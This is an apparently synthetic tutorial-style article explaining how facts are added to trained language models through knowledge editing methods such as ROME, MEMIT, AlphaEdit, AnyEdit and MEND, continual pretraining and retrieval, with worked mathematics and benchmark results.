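# Adding facts to trained language models: editing, continual pretraining, retrieval and the tests for them

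## What a language model knows, and what it means to add a fact

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its developers train it on a very large collection of text, from which it learns facts such as capitals, dates of birth and who married whom. It stops learning facts when training ends, but the world keeps changing, and some of what it learned was wrong or incomplete from the start. Researchers have developed three ways to add or correct facts afterwards without building a new model. They can change a few chosen weights (knowledge editing), train the model further on new text (continual pretraining), or find documents relevant to each question and give them to the model along with it (retrieval augmentation). A model that repeats a new fact on request may still fail to use it to answer a question that depends on it,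 and much of the research concerns this problem.

### Where the facts are

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a passage. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) sets out the standard objective. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it:

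p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights θ, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, to make the following quantity small over the whole corpus:

loss(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. During training, the model always receives the true preceding tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing, and some tests of edited models also use it to score answers.

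The training loss measures only how well a model predicts text. The model learns that the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola to the extent that this helps it predict "Coppola" in sentences about her. It can get better at completing "Grete Stern's husband was" without getting better at completing "Horacio Coppola's wife was", because the two are separate prediction problems.

The network behind most of these models is the Transformer, a stack of layers with two main parts each. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. For every token it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's current representation with learned matrices. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, glosses them as what the token needs, what it offers and the information it carries. The dot product of one token's query with an earlier token's key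 gives a score, and the scores decide how much of each value vector goes into the new representation:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. In "Grete Stern was married to", attention carries information about Stern to the last position.

The feed-forward part (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position by itself:

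FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Barolo notes that these layers hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, and many editing methods change them. Those methods draw on an interpretation from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), in which each column of W₁ acts as a key, a pattern that the incoming vector matches to some degree. The corresponding row of W₂ is a value, and the output is the sum of the values, each weighted by the strength of its key's match. These keys and values are weights, so they stay fixed after training, whereas attention computes its keys and values afresh from each text.

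On this picture, a fact about Stern would be stored in values that her name activates. This is useful but unsettled. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) cite researchers who doubt that MLP neurons "store" facts in any ordinary sense, and they regard how a model organises many connected facts as an open question.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, with no document in the prompt (the text a user or program gives the model). *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) measured it by asking models questions without any supporting text, a task it named closed-book question answering. In open-book question answering, the prompt also includes the source text.

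A model processes text in the prompt with unchanged weights and keeps the result as key and value vectors that later tokens can attend to. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this activation memory. If a prompt contains the sentence "Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola", the model can use attention to retrieve the name of Stern's husband for as long as the sentence stays there. *Learning to Remember* (2026) points out that such memory does not necessarily carry over between conversations. The amount of text a model can handle at once is also limited by its context window.

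A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its developers stop collecting training text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives a cutoff of April 30, 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a launch date of September 8, 2026 on Amazon's cloud service. The model's parametric knowledge was therefore more than four months old on its first day there. A model may also lack a fact from long before its cutoff, such as Stern's marriage in the 1930s, because few pages in its corpus mention it.

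### Triples, and three different jobs

Most research on editing represents a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o). Here the triple is (Grete Stern, married to, Horacio Coppola). *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes a change to a fact as (s, r, o → o′), where a new object replaces the old one and the subject and relation stay the same. This notation is convenient because a triple converts easily into a question with a short answer, but it makes different tasks look more alike than they are.

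Adding a fact that the model lacks is a different task from overwriting one that it "believes", meaning that it gives the same answer consistently whenever asked. Zhang and colleagues call these tasks insertion and modification, and *MMKU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, similarly separates unknown knowledge from knowledge that needs updating. When a fact is unknown, no settled answer competes with the new one. Training has already tuned the weights towards the old answer for a believed fact, perhaps through thousands of sentences in many wordings, so a change that reverses the answer to one wording may leave the answers to others as they were.

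A single wrong answer is not enough to tell which of these tasks is needed. Suppose a model names the wrong man as Stern's husband. It may give the same name however the question is phrased, or it may give a different name each time because it has learned no answer. Only asking the question repeatedly in different words can distinguish the two cases.

Absorbing a whole document is a third task, and triples are poorly suited to it. *Rediscovering Grete Stern and Horacio Coppola*, a short article from Washington University in St. Louis, describes how the pair met in 1932 as students at the Berlin Bauhaus. The Nazi government forced the school to close in 1933, they fled to London and married, and in 1935 they settled in Buenos Aires. Someone could split this story into a dozen triples and still lose the connection between the school's closing and the couple's flight. Ren, Song and colleagues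 (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, allow for such cases by representing an event as several prompt-answer pairs. Someone must still choose the pairs, and a reader of the article could ask questions they don't cover.

### Retraining and the cheaper routes

The most thorough way to update a language model is to collect a newer corpus and retrain from scratch. The model then learns the new fact along with all the others, from text that states it in various wordings and alongside facts that depend on it. Retraining is therefore a natural standard of comparison, and a method that uses less compute can be judged by how closely the model's answers match those it would give if the fact had always been in its corpus. Even retraining doesn't guarantee that the model learns the fact, because a newer corpus still contains old pages with the old answer,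 and a fact that appears only once may have little effect on the model.

Developers do train new models from scratch. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. But nobody would do this to correct one fact about a marriage. According to Barolo, pretraining now takes trillions of tokens and hundreds of days on large clusters of processors. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026) puts pretraining at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day, and a later round of training on example answers at 4.9, less than a seven-hundredth as much. Developers must also repeat instruction training and safety tests for a new base model.

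Knowledge editing takes a single fact, usually a question and its new answer, and makes a small, targeted change to the model. The editor either changes a chosen set of weights or attaches a small extra module and leaves the original weights alone. Everything else about the model is supposed to stay the same. In *Bring Your Own Knowledge*, Wang, Stoll and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly, to include retrieval, and reserve "model editing" for changes to parameters. The narrower sense of knowledge editing is more practical for comparing ways of adding facts.

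In continual pretraining, developers resume next-token training on new documents. The architecture and loss stay the same, but in principle every weight can change. Developers don't specify which facts should change or where in the network to store them. The model later answers questions closed-book, without looking up the documents.

Retrieval augmentation adds facts to a store of documents outside the model and leaves the weights unchanged. A search component picks passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) argues that this is not true knowledge injection, since the facts remain outside the parameters and the model cannot consolidate them with the knowledge it already has. The distinction matters little to a user who only wants to know whom Stern married, as long as the search finds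 the right page. It matters more when the search fails or when nothing in the question suggests that a search is needed.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and forgetting

Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are example questions with target answers. The loss usually counts only the answer tokens, so the model learns to produce "Horacio Coppola" after the question, but not the question itself. Otherwise, the training works as in pretraining. Continual pretraining differs from supervised fine-tuning mainly in its data, which is running text that isn't divided into questions and answers.

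Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs memory to match. An adapter is a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original ones stay frozen. The best-known kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, LoRA adds a second term:

h = xW + xAB

If W is a d × d matrix, A is d × r and B is r × d, with r much smaller than d. Training changes only A and B. For d = 4,096, a common size in models with eight billion parameters, W holds about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. The small r also restricts what training can change, because the product AB can alter the layer's behaviour in only r independent directions.

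All such training risks catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skills through later training or edits. The problem is much older than language models; Wang and colleagues cite work by McCloskey and Cohen from 1989. It arises because many facts depend on the same weights, and a loss computed on new text contains no term for the old facts. If a weight change that helps with Stern's husband spoils an answer about someone else, the loss doesn't reflect the damage. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) lists forgetting and the computation required among the known drawbacks of continual pretraining.

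Developers can mix old text into the new, penalise large changes to important weights, or train only an adapter, but none of these methods guarantees that the model will keep what it already knows. LoRA, for instance, leaves the original weights W unchanged but adds the term xAB to the layer's output for every input, including inputs unrelated to the new fact.

### Four measures of an added fact

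A successful edit has to change some answers and leave the rest alone. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) define an editing scope that contains the edited question and its equivalents. The model should give the new answer to questions within this scope and answer unrelated questions as before. They derive three measures from this, reliability, generalization and locality, and add portability as a fourth. Ren and colleagues write out all four for a model after t edits. Let f₀(x) be the original model's most probable answer to question x, and fₜ(x) the edited model's. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

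Reliability = average of 1[fₜ(x) = y] over the edited questions x and their new answers y

Generalization = average of 1[fₜ(x) = y] over paraphrases of those questions

Locality = average of 1[fₜ(x) = f₀(x)] over unrelated questions

Portability = average of 1[fₜ(x) = y] over questions whose answers depend on the new facts

When t is greater than one, the averages cover every fact edited so far, so the score falls if a later edit destroys an earlier one. Because the formulas don't involve the model's weights, they apply equally to a model after further training or to a model together with its search component.

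The Stern question comes from QAEdit, a set of questions that Yang, Sun and colleagues assembled for testing edited models in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). The first three rows below come from their entry for it. They leave out portability, so the two-step question in the last row is not from QAEdit.

| Measure | Question after the edit | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
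| Generalization | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Locality | When was the clock tower built in London? | The model's answer before the edit |
| Portability | Where was Grete Stern's husband born? | Buenos Aires |

In the locality row, QAEdit lists 1859 as the answer, but the formula compares the edited model's answer with the unedited model's, not with the correct one. If the unedited model answered 1858, an edited model that still answers 1858 passes, and one that now answers 1859 fails. Zhang and colleagues score locality this way and mention that some other work scores performance on the unrelated questions instead, so locality figures from different papers may measure different things.

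Portability is the measure closest to what people want from an added fact. To answer the two-step question, the model has to combine the new triple with another, (Horacio Coppola, born in, Buenos Aires), which WashU confirms and the edit did not supply. A model that has only learned to produce "Horacio Coppola" whenever Stern's name comes up will get it wrong. Yao and colleagues include two other kinds of question under portability. One replaces the subject with an alias. The other reverses the relation and asks for Coppola's wife, and they use it only for suitable relations, such as one-to-one relations.

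A single two-step question can give a misleading result. A model that never learned Coppola's birthplace will fail even if the edit worked, so a careful tester first checks that it can answer the second step alone. A model might also answer "Buenos Aires" because it associates the city with Stern, who lived there for decades, without using the new fact about her husband.

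## Writing a fact into chosen weights

Most editing methods that change a model's own weights first pick a place in the network that seems to supply the fact, then compute a change to the weights there. Researchers call this approach locate-then-edit. Its best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix in one feed-forward layer, and many later methods are variations on its formula.

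### One matrix as a store of facts

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* describes each neuron in a feed-forward layer as having its own key and value. ROME instead treats the layer's whole second matrix, W, as a single store. W takes a vector of neuron activations k and produces the output Wk. (Papers on editing write vectors as columns, so W is the transpose of the W₂ used earlier.) If Wk₁ ≈ v₁, Wk₂ ≈ v₂ and so on for a long list of key-value pairs, multiplying W by a key retrieves its value. This idea, called linear associative memory, dates from 1972.

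Every entry of the matrix W contributes to many key-value pairs, so changing one key's value also changes the values of other keys that overlap with it. Most of the mathematics of editing is about limiting this side effect.

For the triple (Grete Stern, married to, Horacio Coppola), the key is a vector that represents Stern. The value represents what the layer adds about her, including her marriage. An edit keeps the key and gives it a new value.

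### Causal tracing

An editor still has to choose a layer and the token at which to read the key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an experiment called causal tracing to guide these choices. The experiment runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle".

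1. In the clean run, the experimenter records the hidden state (the vector that represents a token so far) for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the experimenter copies one clean hidden state back in at a single token and layer, and lets the model compute the rest.

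The indirect effect of that state is the probability it recovers:

indirect effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noised subject)

Meng and colleagues ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring states near the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected so close to the answer. Surprisingly, so did restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name, where restoring one state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. They then restored only the feed-forward outputs or only the attention outputs at that token to see which part of the layer was responsible. Restoring the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs recovered 1.6.

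From this they proposed that the middle feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and add its attributes to the hidden state at the last token of its name. In their account, attention in higher layers then copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold a given fact equally well, which would allow an editor to change just one layer. But the feed-forward figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once. Restoring a single layer's feed-forward output generally had a negligible effect, so the experiment could not identify one layer as the location of a fact.

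### ROME's update

ROME needs a key k* for the subject and a value v* for the new fact. To get k*, the editor puts the name "Grete Stern" after each of 50 short random prefixes, reads the activations that enter W at the last token of the name, and averages them. Averaging makes the key depend less on any one context.

To get v*, the editor leaves the weights alone and searches for a vector z that would produce the right answer if it replaced the layer's output at that token. Gradient descent minimises the following, averaged over the random beginnings:

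−log P("Horacio Coppola" | "Grete Stern was married to"; output = z) + KL

The KL term measures how much z changes the model's predictions after "Grete Stern is a", and discourages a vector that makes the model treat Stern as a different kind of thing. The key depends on her name, not the relation, so v* replaces everything the layer adds about her at that token. The KL term protects only the information that affects predictions after "is a".

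The last step is to find a new matrix that sends k* to v* and otherwise behaves like the old one. Let D be the change to W, and let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text. ROME solves

minimise ½‖DK‖² subject to (W + D)k* = v*

Here DK is the shift in the outputs for ordinary keys, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers Λ for the constraint gives

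L = ½‖DK‖² − Λᵀ((W + D)k* − v*)

At the minimum the derivative with respect to D is zero, so

D KKᵀ = Λ k*ᵀ

Writing C for KKᵀ, which is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse,

D = Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Substituting this into the constraint gives Wk* + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = v*, and therefore

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the gap between the value the editor wants and the one W gives now. The change D is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. Nobody has the full set of keys from pretraining, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

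A case with two dimensions shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, and suppose ordinary text produces the key (1, 0) four times for each time it produces (0, 1), so that C = diag(4, 1). The editor wants k* = (1, 1) to give v* = (1, 3). With matrices written row by row:

C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

v* − Wk* = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2)

Λ = (0, 2) / 1.25 = (0, 1.6)

D = [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]]

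W + D = [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]]

The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (1, 3), as required. The output for the frequent key (1, 0) changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4), a shift of 0.4. The output for the rare key (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (0, 2.6), a shift of 1.6. If C were the identity, both outputs would shift by 1. ROME makes the larger change to the output for the key that is rare in ordinary text, which lowers the total squared shift over the five ordinary keys from 5 to 3.2.

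Both outputs also shift in the direction of Λ. The edit moves the output for any key k by Λ times k*ᵀC⁻¹k. If another photographer's key resembles Stern's, the edit therefore shifts that photographer's output by part of the amount it shifts Stern's, so a good test of an edit includes similar subjects as well as clock towers.

Meng and colleagues built such a test, CounterFact, from 21,919 deliberately false statements. After each ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, they checked whether the model gave the new, false object a higher probability than the true one. It did so for 100 percent of the edited prompts and 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For similar subjects, where the true object should remain more probable, it did so 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100 percent on the edited prompts, but only 40.4 percent on similar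 subjects. Because the test only compares two probabilities, it is easier to pass than one that checks what the model writes in answer to an open question.

The text that edited models wrote was less reassuring, because it included made-up facts. After an edit that made medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had affected more than a single phrase, but the model guessed the details of Curie's new career. Meng and colleagues list this guessing among the method's limits. They also found that edits work in only one direction. Changing the answer about Stern's husband changes only the value for Stern's key. The question about Coppola's wife depends on Coppola's key, so it needs a second edit.

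### Many facts at once

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. Let the columns of K₁ be the new keys and those of V₁ their target values, and let K₀ hold the old keys. MEMIT drops the requirement that each new pair must fit exactly and minimises a sum of two errors:

‖DK₀‖² + ‖(W + D)K₁ − V₁‖²

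Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

D = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

R contains the differences between the target and current values. C₀ is K₀K₀ᵀ, which MEMIT estimates as λ times the average of kkᵀ over sampled text. The factor λ, typically 15,000, sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same objective, in which ROME treats the new fact as an equality and MEMIT treats it as a least-squares target. In the small example, with C₀ = diag(4, 1) and the same single edit, MEMIT's formula gives D = [[0, 0], [0.22, 0.89]]. MEMIT writes the new fact only partway, so k* now gives (1, 2.11) instead of (1, 3), and the frequent and rare keys shift by 0.22 and 0.89, roughly half as much as under ROME.

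MEMIT recovers some of this shortfall by editing several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then works upwards, editing layer 3 to close one-sixth of the gap between the current state and the desired one, layer 4 to close one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, which it edits to close the rest. It runs the model again after editing each layer, because the change alters the keys in the layers above.

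Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J. The edited model correctly answered 96.7 percent of the questions and 89.7 percent of paraphrases, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left the model with 21.0 percent accuracy on the edited questions and 0.9 percent on the unrelated ones.

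### Keeping the old outputs fixed

MEMIT's penalty makes changes to old outputs costly, but it doesn't rule them out. AlphaEdit tries to. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict the update to directions that the preserved keys don't use. These directions form the null space of K₀ (strictly, its left null space). If a matrix P projects onto it, then PK₀ = 0, and any update of the form DP satisfies

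(W + DP)K₀ = WK₀

So the outputs for the preserved keys do not change, however large D is. To build P, the editor computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, keeps those with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix U, and sets P = UUᵀ. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and they need to compute P only once per edited layer.

With the old outputs safe, the objective no longer needs a term for them. It contains the error on the new facts, a penalty on the size of the update, and a penalty on disturbing the keys K_p of earlier edits. The solution is

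DP = R K₁ᵀ P (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

AlphaEdit couldn't change anything in the two-dimensional example, because ordinary keys use both directions and the null space is empty. If ordinary text almost never used the second direction, and the editor counted it as unused, then P would be diag(0, 1) and the update would be [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. The output for the frequent key (1, 0) would stay the same. The output for the edited key would become (1, 2), which is only halfway to its target because the method penalizes large updates.

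Real models are closer to the second case, where "unused" is a matter of degree. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every direction whose eigenvalue is at most 0.01 as unused. Preserved keys can have small components in those directions, so the protection is approximate. It also covers only knowledge that the Wikipedia sample represents. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) add in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that the editor must have read the subject's key at the right token and module, or the update protects the wrong directions.

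The results fit this reading. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, the model preferred the new object on 98.9 percent of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7 percent under MEMIT. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the true object 67.9 percent of the time, down from 89.5 percent before the edits. That is better than MEMIT's 51.6 percent, but still a large loss for a method designed to preserve old knowledge. Suresh and Hariharan closely reproduced these scores but got uneven results on newer models, which they attributed to the method's assumptions about layer structure. They also found that its protection of old knowledge weakened after about 5,000 edits.

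### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, measured how strongly each layer's states restored each fact, and applied ROME at nine layers. If the assumption were right, an edit would work better at layers whose states restored the fact more strongly.

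A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

In that regression, tracing had little variation to explain within a layer, because ROME achieved more than 96 percent of the possible gain in probability at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues' other experiments partly address this problem. They used four editing methods and five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. The layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most in a task with little practical use that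 they built to resemble tracing, where the editor trains the model to give the true answer even when noise obscures the subject.

Their explanation is that each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running sum, so a large enough addition at one layer can override what the others have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives a more detailed mechanism, showing that in GPT-2 XL a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to changing the layer's activations along one direction. It argues that such directions probably exist in every feed-forward layer between two parts of the network where one passes a feature to the other. An editor could use these directions whether or not the layer helps recall the fact.

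This also weakens the original ROME paper's argument that the success of the edits confirmed the facts were in those layers. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) looked for the best possible edit at each of several places in a model. In its example, edits at random places could change the model's behaviour as effectively as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence about where the behaviour came from.

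Tracing a single fact also gives different results for different wordings of the prompt. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the peak was at layer 16 for one wording, layer 12 for another and layer 20 for a third. Someone using tracing to choose which layer to edit would choose a different one for each wording.

The evidence for tracing is stronger when results are averaged. Meng and colleagues tried ROME at every layer of GPT-2 XL, and on average the edits generalised best in the middle layers that tracing had identified, and at the last token of the subject. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped to identify that token. How closely average tracing results match average editing success seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that write by filling in masked words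 rather than from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other.

Another defence of localization is that the usual method finds the wrong components. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the components that look up a fact about a subject from those that later extract the answer, and argues that tracing based on the output mostly finds the latter. Confining gradient updates to the lookup components made the old answers harder to bring back with other prompts. The old answers also returned more slowly, or not at all, when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. This is a stricter test than Hase and colleagues used. Edits in almost any location may change the answer to the original question, but the location may still affect how thoroughly an edit replaces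 the old fact.

Someone who only needs a layer where edits work well can find one by trial and error. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer of three models to find its best layer, then tested a single fixed layer for all facts. On zsRE, the fixed layer in GPT-2 XL scored 0.999 for rewriting the fact, against 1.000 when each fact was edited at its own best layer. On WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, it scored 0.826 against 0.890, while the layer chosen by tracing scored 0.689. The best fixed layer differed between models but changed little between datasets, so an editor can find it with trial edits on a small sample.

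Datta and colleagues also offer a faster way to estimate it. For each layer, they compute the dot product of the loss gradients for the old and new answers, and sum it over the sample. They then edit the layer with the highest total. With GPT-2 XL and three editing methods, this gave an overall score about 2 percent higher on average than tracing did, and tracing beat a random choice. Tracing is therefore usable as a rough guide to which layers to edit in a given model, though it is a poor guide for an individual fact. Some researchers still use it, including in *Moir* (2026), which averages it over 100 prompts per model to select a range of layers for MEMIT.

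### Texts that don't fit a triple

All these methods assume a subject with a last token and an answer of a few words, but much of what people want to add has neither. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) considers rules, which a model may need to give as a formula, describe in words or apply to a case. In tracing, these forms peaked in different ranges of layers, so its method updates two groups of layers separately. A proof, a program or the story of how Stern and Coppola left Germany is even harder to add, because each part has to fit with the ones before it.

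*AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examines why the usual methods fail on such material. These methods optimise the hidden state at one token, on the assumption that the whole answer will follow. For code or mathematics, the unedited model often gives the target text a very low probability, and that one vector has to make up the whole difference. The vector's influence also fades as the answer gets longer. In the paper's tests, MEMIT and AlphaEdit got much worse once the target passed about 30 tokens.

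AnyEdit replaces the one large edit with a chain of small ones:

1. The editor splits the target text Y into chunks Y₁, …, Y_K, either at sentence boundaries or after a fixed number of tokens.
2. The last token of each chunk becomes a place to edit, and causal tracing selects the layers.
3. With the question and the earlier chunks as input, gradient descent finds a hidden state at that token that makes the next chunk likely.
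4. A least-squares update of the kind MEMIT uses changes the weights so that they produce these hidden states.

The probability of a long text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so each edit only has to raise the probability of one part. Jiang and colleagues edited one text at a time into Llama 3 8B and used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for shared word sequences, to measure how closely the model's answer matched the target. On UnKEBench, a benchmark of free-text edits, the unedited model scored 23.7, MEMIT 30.5 and AnyEdit 93.0. Adding the chain of edits to MEMIT raised the time per edit from about 16 to 21 seconds.

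A high ROUGE-L score shows that the model can recite the text, which is what the chain trains it to do. The model learns to produce each chunk from the wording of the one before it, so the knowledge may be hard to reach from any other starting point. The evidence is mixed. Rephrasing the question did not lower scores on UnKEBench with Llama 3 8B, but on the CounterFact portion of AKEW, another free-text benchmark, AnyEdit's score fell from 95.9 on the original questions to 46.5 on paraphrases.

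Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiEdit*, deal with a different problem, which is that free-text edits interfere with each other when they arrive one after another. They argue that the last token of a chunk is often a poor place to edit, since its key blends many earlier words and lies among the most common directions. They choose keys with a high leverage score instead:

leverage(k) = kᵀ Σ⁻¹ k

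Σ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, so this is the denominator of ROME's Λ up to a constant. Changing the output at a key by R costs at least ‖R‖² / leverage(k) in disturbance to ordinary outputs. In the two-dimensional example, with C in place of Σ, the frequent key (1, 0) has a leverage of 0.25 and the rare key (0, 1) has a leverage of 1. Moving an output by 2 would therefore cost 16 at the frequent key and 4 at the rare one. ManiEdit splits the text at tokens with high leverage and applies

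D = R KᵀP (PKKᵀP + λΣ)⁻¹

K holds the keys of the current edit. The formula resembles AlphaEdit's, but here P removes directions that earlier edits used. This strictly protects those edits, while the λΣ term protects pretrained knowledge through a penalty, as in MEMIT.

Liu and colleagues applied 500 UnKEBench edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B and then tested all of them. ManiEdit scored 37.3 on ROUGE-L. AnyEdit, which its designers had not optimised for this setting, scored 14.4, below the 23.7 that Jiang and colleagues measured for the unedited model. On BERTScore, which compares meaning more than wording, ManiEdit scored 76.2 and AnyEdit 11.6. ManiEdit's answers therefore stayed close to the subject of the texts but lost much of their wording.

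## Learned editors and added memory modules

ROME and its successors solve an equation for the change to a model's weights. Other methods train a second network on many example edits to propose the change. A third group leaves the original weights alone and stores new facts in an added module, which is used only when a question concerns one of those facts.

### Training a network to make edits

Fine-tuning a model on a single corrected answer tends to overfit, which hurts both generalization and locality. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which uses a small editor network to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted change to the model's weights.

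The gradient for a d × d weight matrix has d² entries. Even a single linear layer that read all of them and produced two vectors of length d would need 2d³ weights, or two trillion when d is 10,000. MEND gets around this by splitting the gradient into two vectors. For one token, let the edited layer compute z = Wu, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Since zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼuⱼ, the chain rule gives

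∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ)(∂zᵢ/∂Wᵢⱼ) = δᵢuⱼ

The whole gradient is therefore δuᵀ, which has rank one, like ROME's update. The editor network only has to read u and δ, which together hold 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million. For a text of several tokens the gradient is a sum of such products, and MEND transforms each pair separately:

(ũ, δ̃) = g(u, δ)

W_new = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ

Here g is the editor network and α is a learned step size. Before training, g returns its input unchanged, so MEND begins as roughly one step of ordinary fine-tuning and learns to improve on it. When Mitchell and colleagues initialized g with random weights instead, edit success on a text-generation task fell from 0.86 to 0.27.

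Each training example contains an edit (x, y), a paraphrase x′ with its answer y′, and an unrelated input x_u. MEND makes the edit using x and y, then scores the edited model on the other two inputs:

loss = −0.1 log p_edited(y′ | x′) + KL(p_original(· | x_u) ‖ p_edited(· | x_u))

The first term rewards the right answer to the paraphrase, and the second penalises any change in predictions for the unrelated input. Training adjusts only MEND's editor network, which learns generalization and locality from examples. This training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than ten billion parameters.

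On GPT-J, MEND's edit success (average accuracy on edited inputs and their variants) was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for fine-tuning, and it did less damage to the model's other predictions. MEND is also fast once trained: Meng and colleagues timed 10,000 updates to GPT-J at 98 seconds, while ROME took more than 12 hours. But the learned scope of an edit can be wrong. After an edit that made Andrés Manuel López Obrador president of Mexico, a small model also named him as vice president.

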